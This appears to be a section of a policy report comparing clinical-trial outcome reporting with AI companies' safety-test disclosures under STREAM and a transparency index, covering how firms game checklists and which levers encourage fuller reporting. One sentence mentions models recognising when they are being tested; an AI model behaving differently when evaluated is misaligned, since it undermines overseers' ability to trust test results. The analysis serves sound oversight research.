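Before a trial starts, medical researchers can register which outcomes they will measure. Anyone can then compare the published paper with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which requires authors to report the outcomes they planned and explain any changes.

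Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that broke this rule. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals published none. Because the study was observational, it doesn't show whether checking papers improves later ones.

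The same approach could work for AI companies. If the invented company had registered a plan to run its virology test ten times and report the average, readers could have seen that it reported 62% but left out the promised average. STREAM doesn't require registration, but a regulator could ask for the full test plan in advance. Checking would take time, since Goldacre and colleagues spent between one and seven hours on each medical trial.

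### A legal duty with little enforcement

A 2007 US law requires those running most clinical trials of drugs and medical devices to post summary results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's main completion date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine those who don't, but usually only warns them. According to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, the FDA has sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and only eight formal notices since 2021. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that, in response to a petition, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to start imposing fines.

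In March 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials it analysed had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. According to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers failure to publish trial data*, these trials were past their deadline and the law very probably covered them. The figure is hard to compare with other estimates because the FDA didn't disclose the period it examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes.

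Researchers may report even less when no law requires it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of the universities' overdue trials had no results on the registry. It counted only four of those trials as covered by US law, although a court ruling that year probably extended the law to more of them. The contrast suggests a legal duty helps even when fines are rare. But the two groups of trials differ in many ways, and some of the British researchers may have published their results elsewhere.

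### Why a company might disclose less

Detailed reports give critics more to criticise. Reed and colleagues listed many failings for the three companies they assessed but gave no grades to companies that had published nothing. And cheema could criticise how Anthropic handled models that recognise when they are being tested because Anthropic had published how often this happened.

Legal risk also gives companies a reason to report less. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results at launch. Ability scores help sell a model, whereas evidence that a company knew about a risk could help someone sue the company. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data.

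Competitors and attackers also read the reports. Google told the index's researchers that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could reveal its methods to rivals and help "bad actors". It also worried that describing its training data could help someone poison that data. These reasons are plausible, and specific enough for an expert to examine. Anthropic, by contrast, explained its omission of 27 of the 100 items with the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Some of those omissions may be justified, but readers can't tell which.

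A company can also drop a test that nobody requires. Suppose the invented company runs five biology tests and documents four of them well. It could improve its STREAM grades by describing the fifth properly or by leaving it out of the next report. Leaving it out takes less work, and STREAM has no criterion for how many tests a company should run. An assessor should therefore list the tests in each report and ask about any that were dropped since the last one. Companies can also stop publishing whole documents, as Meta did when it published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

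### How to game a checklist

Suppose a checklist asks how a company created the answer key for a test and how it controlled the quality. The invented company writes:

Subject-matter experts wrote the answer key and revised it repeatedly. It then went through several rounds of quality review.

This answers both parts of the question but leaves out how many experts took part, their fields, whether anyone independent checked their work, and how many errors the reviews found. A lenient scorer would give full marks, and a strict one would struggle to name a rule the company had broken.

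In early editions of the transparency index, one criterion gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities. Wan and colleagues decided that answers as broad as "text generation" were useless, so the 2025 criterion requires companies to state which capabilities they specifically optimised the model for. Closing such a loophole makes the scores more meaningful but harder to compare with earlier years.

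McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM's narrow questions to rule out such answers. Faced with the question about independent review of the answer key, the invented company would have to name a reviewer, admit there wasn't one, or leave an obvious gap. Naming a reviewer who doesn't exist would be a false statement, which is much riskier than a vague one.

Experience with the index suggests that companies will follow STREAM's sample answers closely. When Wan and colleagues included sample answers in their 2025 template, IBM copied the format in almost every response and filled it with real figures, including its model's scores on seven kinds of harm. Another company could fill the same format with generalities, so scorers should look for facts rather than a familiar layout.

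Companies can still satisfy some STREAM criteria with vague statements. For example, a company could arguably meet the criterion on predictions by writing "We expect moderate improvement on this test over the next six months," which would be consistent with almost any later result. A revised standard could ask for a predicted range of scores, which readers could compare with the next report.

Companies can also tick a checklist item without doing what it requires. Medical researchers have done this, perhaps through carelessness. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found inconsistencies between the checklists authors submitted and what their papers reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of thigmotactic behaviour* describes a paper that came with an ARRIVE checklist but didn't report how the researchers chose the sample size or which animals they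 excluded. An assessor can use a company's completed checklist to find the relevant passages, but should grade only those passages.

### The evidence for each lever

Public rankings seem to prompt some disclosures. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, which for most of the American ones included protecting their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about that protection. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of the new disclosures. Companies also corrected, clarified or updated an average of 18.9 items after seeing their draft scores. There was no comparison group, so the companies might have published some of this information anyway.

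Rankings probably work best on companies that want to avoid embarrassment. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. A company that doesn't mind coming last can ignore the ranking. Nobody has measured whether newer comparisons, such as the trading cards from Free Systems, affect what companies publish.

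There is only indirect evidence that **procurement rules** lead companies to report more fully. Four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses averaged 68 points in the 2025 index, while seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, so it has a reason to ask about training data and safety tests. But four companies are a very small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. A government could get better evidence by requiring complete reports for some contracts and comparing what bidders published before and after the requirement.

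The case that **insurance** leads companies to report more fully is still theoretical. An insurer could charge more when a company's report leaves out important facts, but it could also get those facts privately, in which case the public report wouldn't change.

The FDA's experience supports a clear legal duty, but can't show how much more companies would report if penalties were common. An AI regulator could start by publishing notices about missing items, which would take few resources. The EU may soon provide a better test, because the AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data. Companies have disclosed little about this data, earning only 15% of the index's points in 2025 for describing its size, content and availability.

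Nobody has tested whether **credit for justified redaction**, such as STREAM's attestations, leads companies to disclose more, but the index offers a hint. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason to withhold some information, yet both described how they protect their models from theft, because the criterion required only a description general enough not to help a thief. Companies may disclose more when a standard requires only the least sensitive version of a fact. To keep redaction credit from becoming another loophole, an assessor should require a reason specific to each omission.
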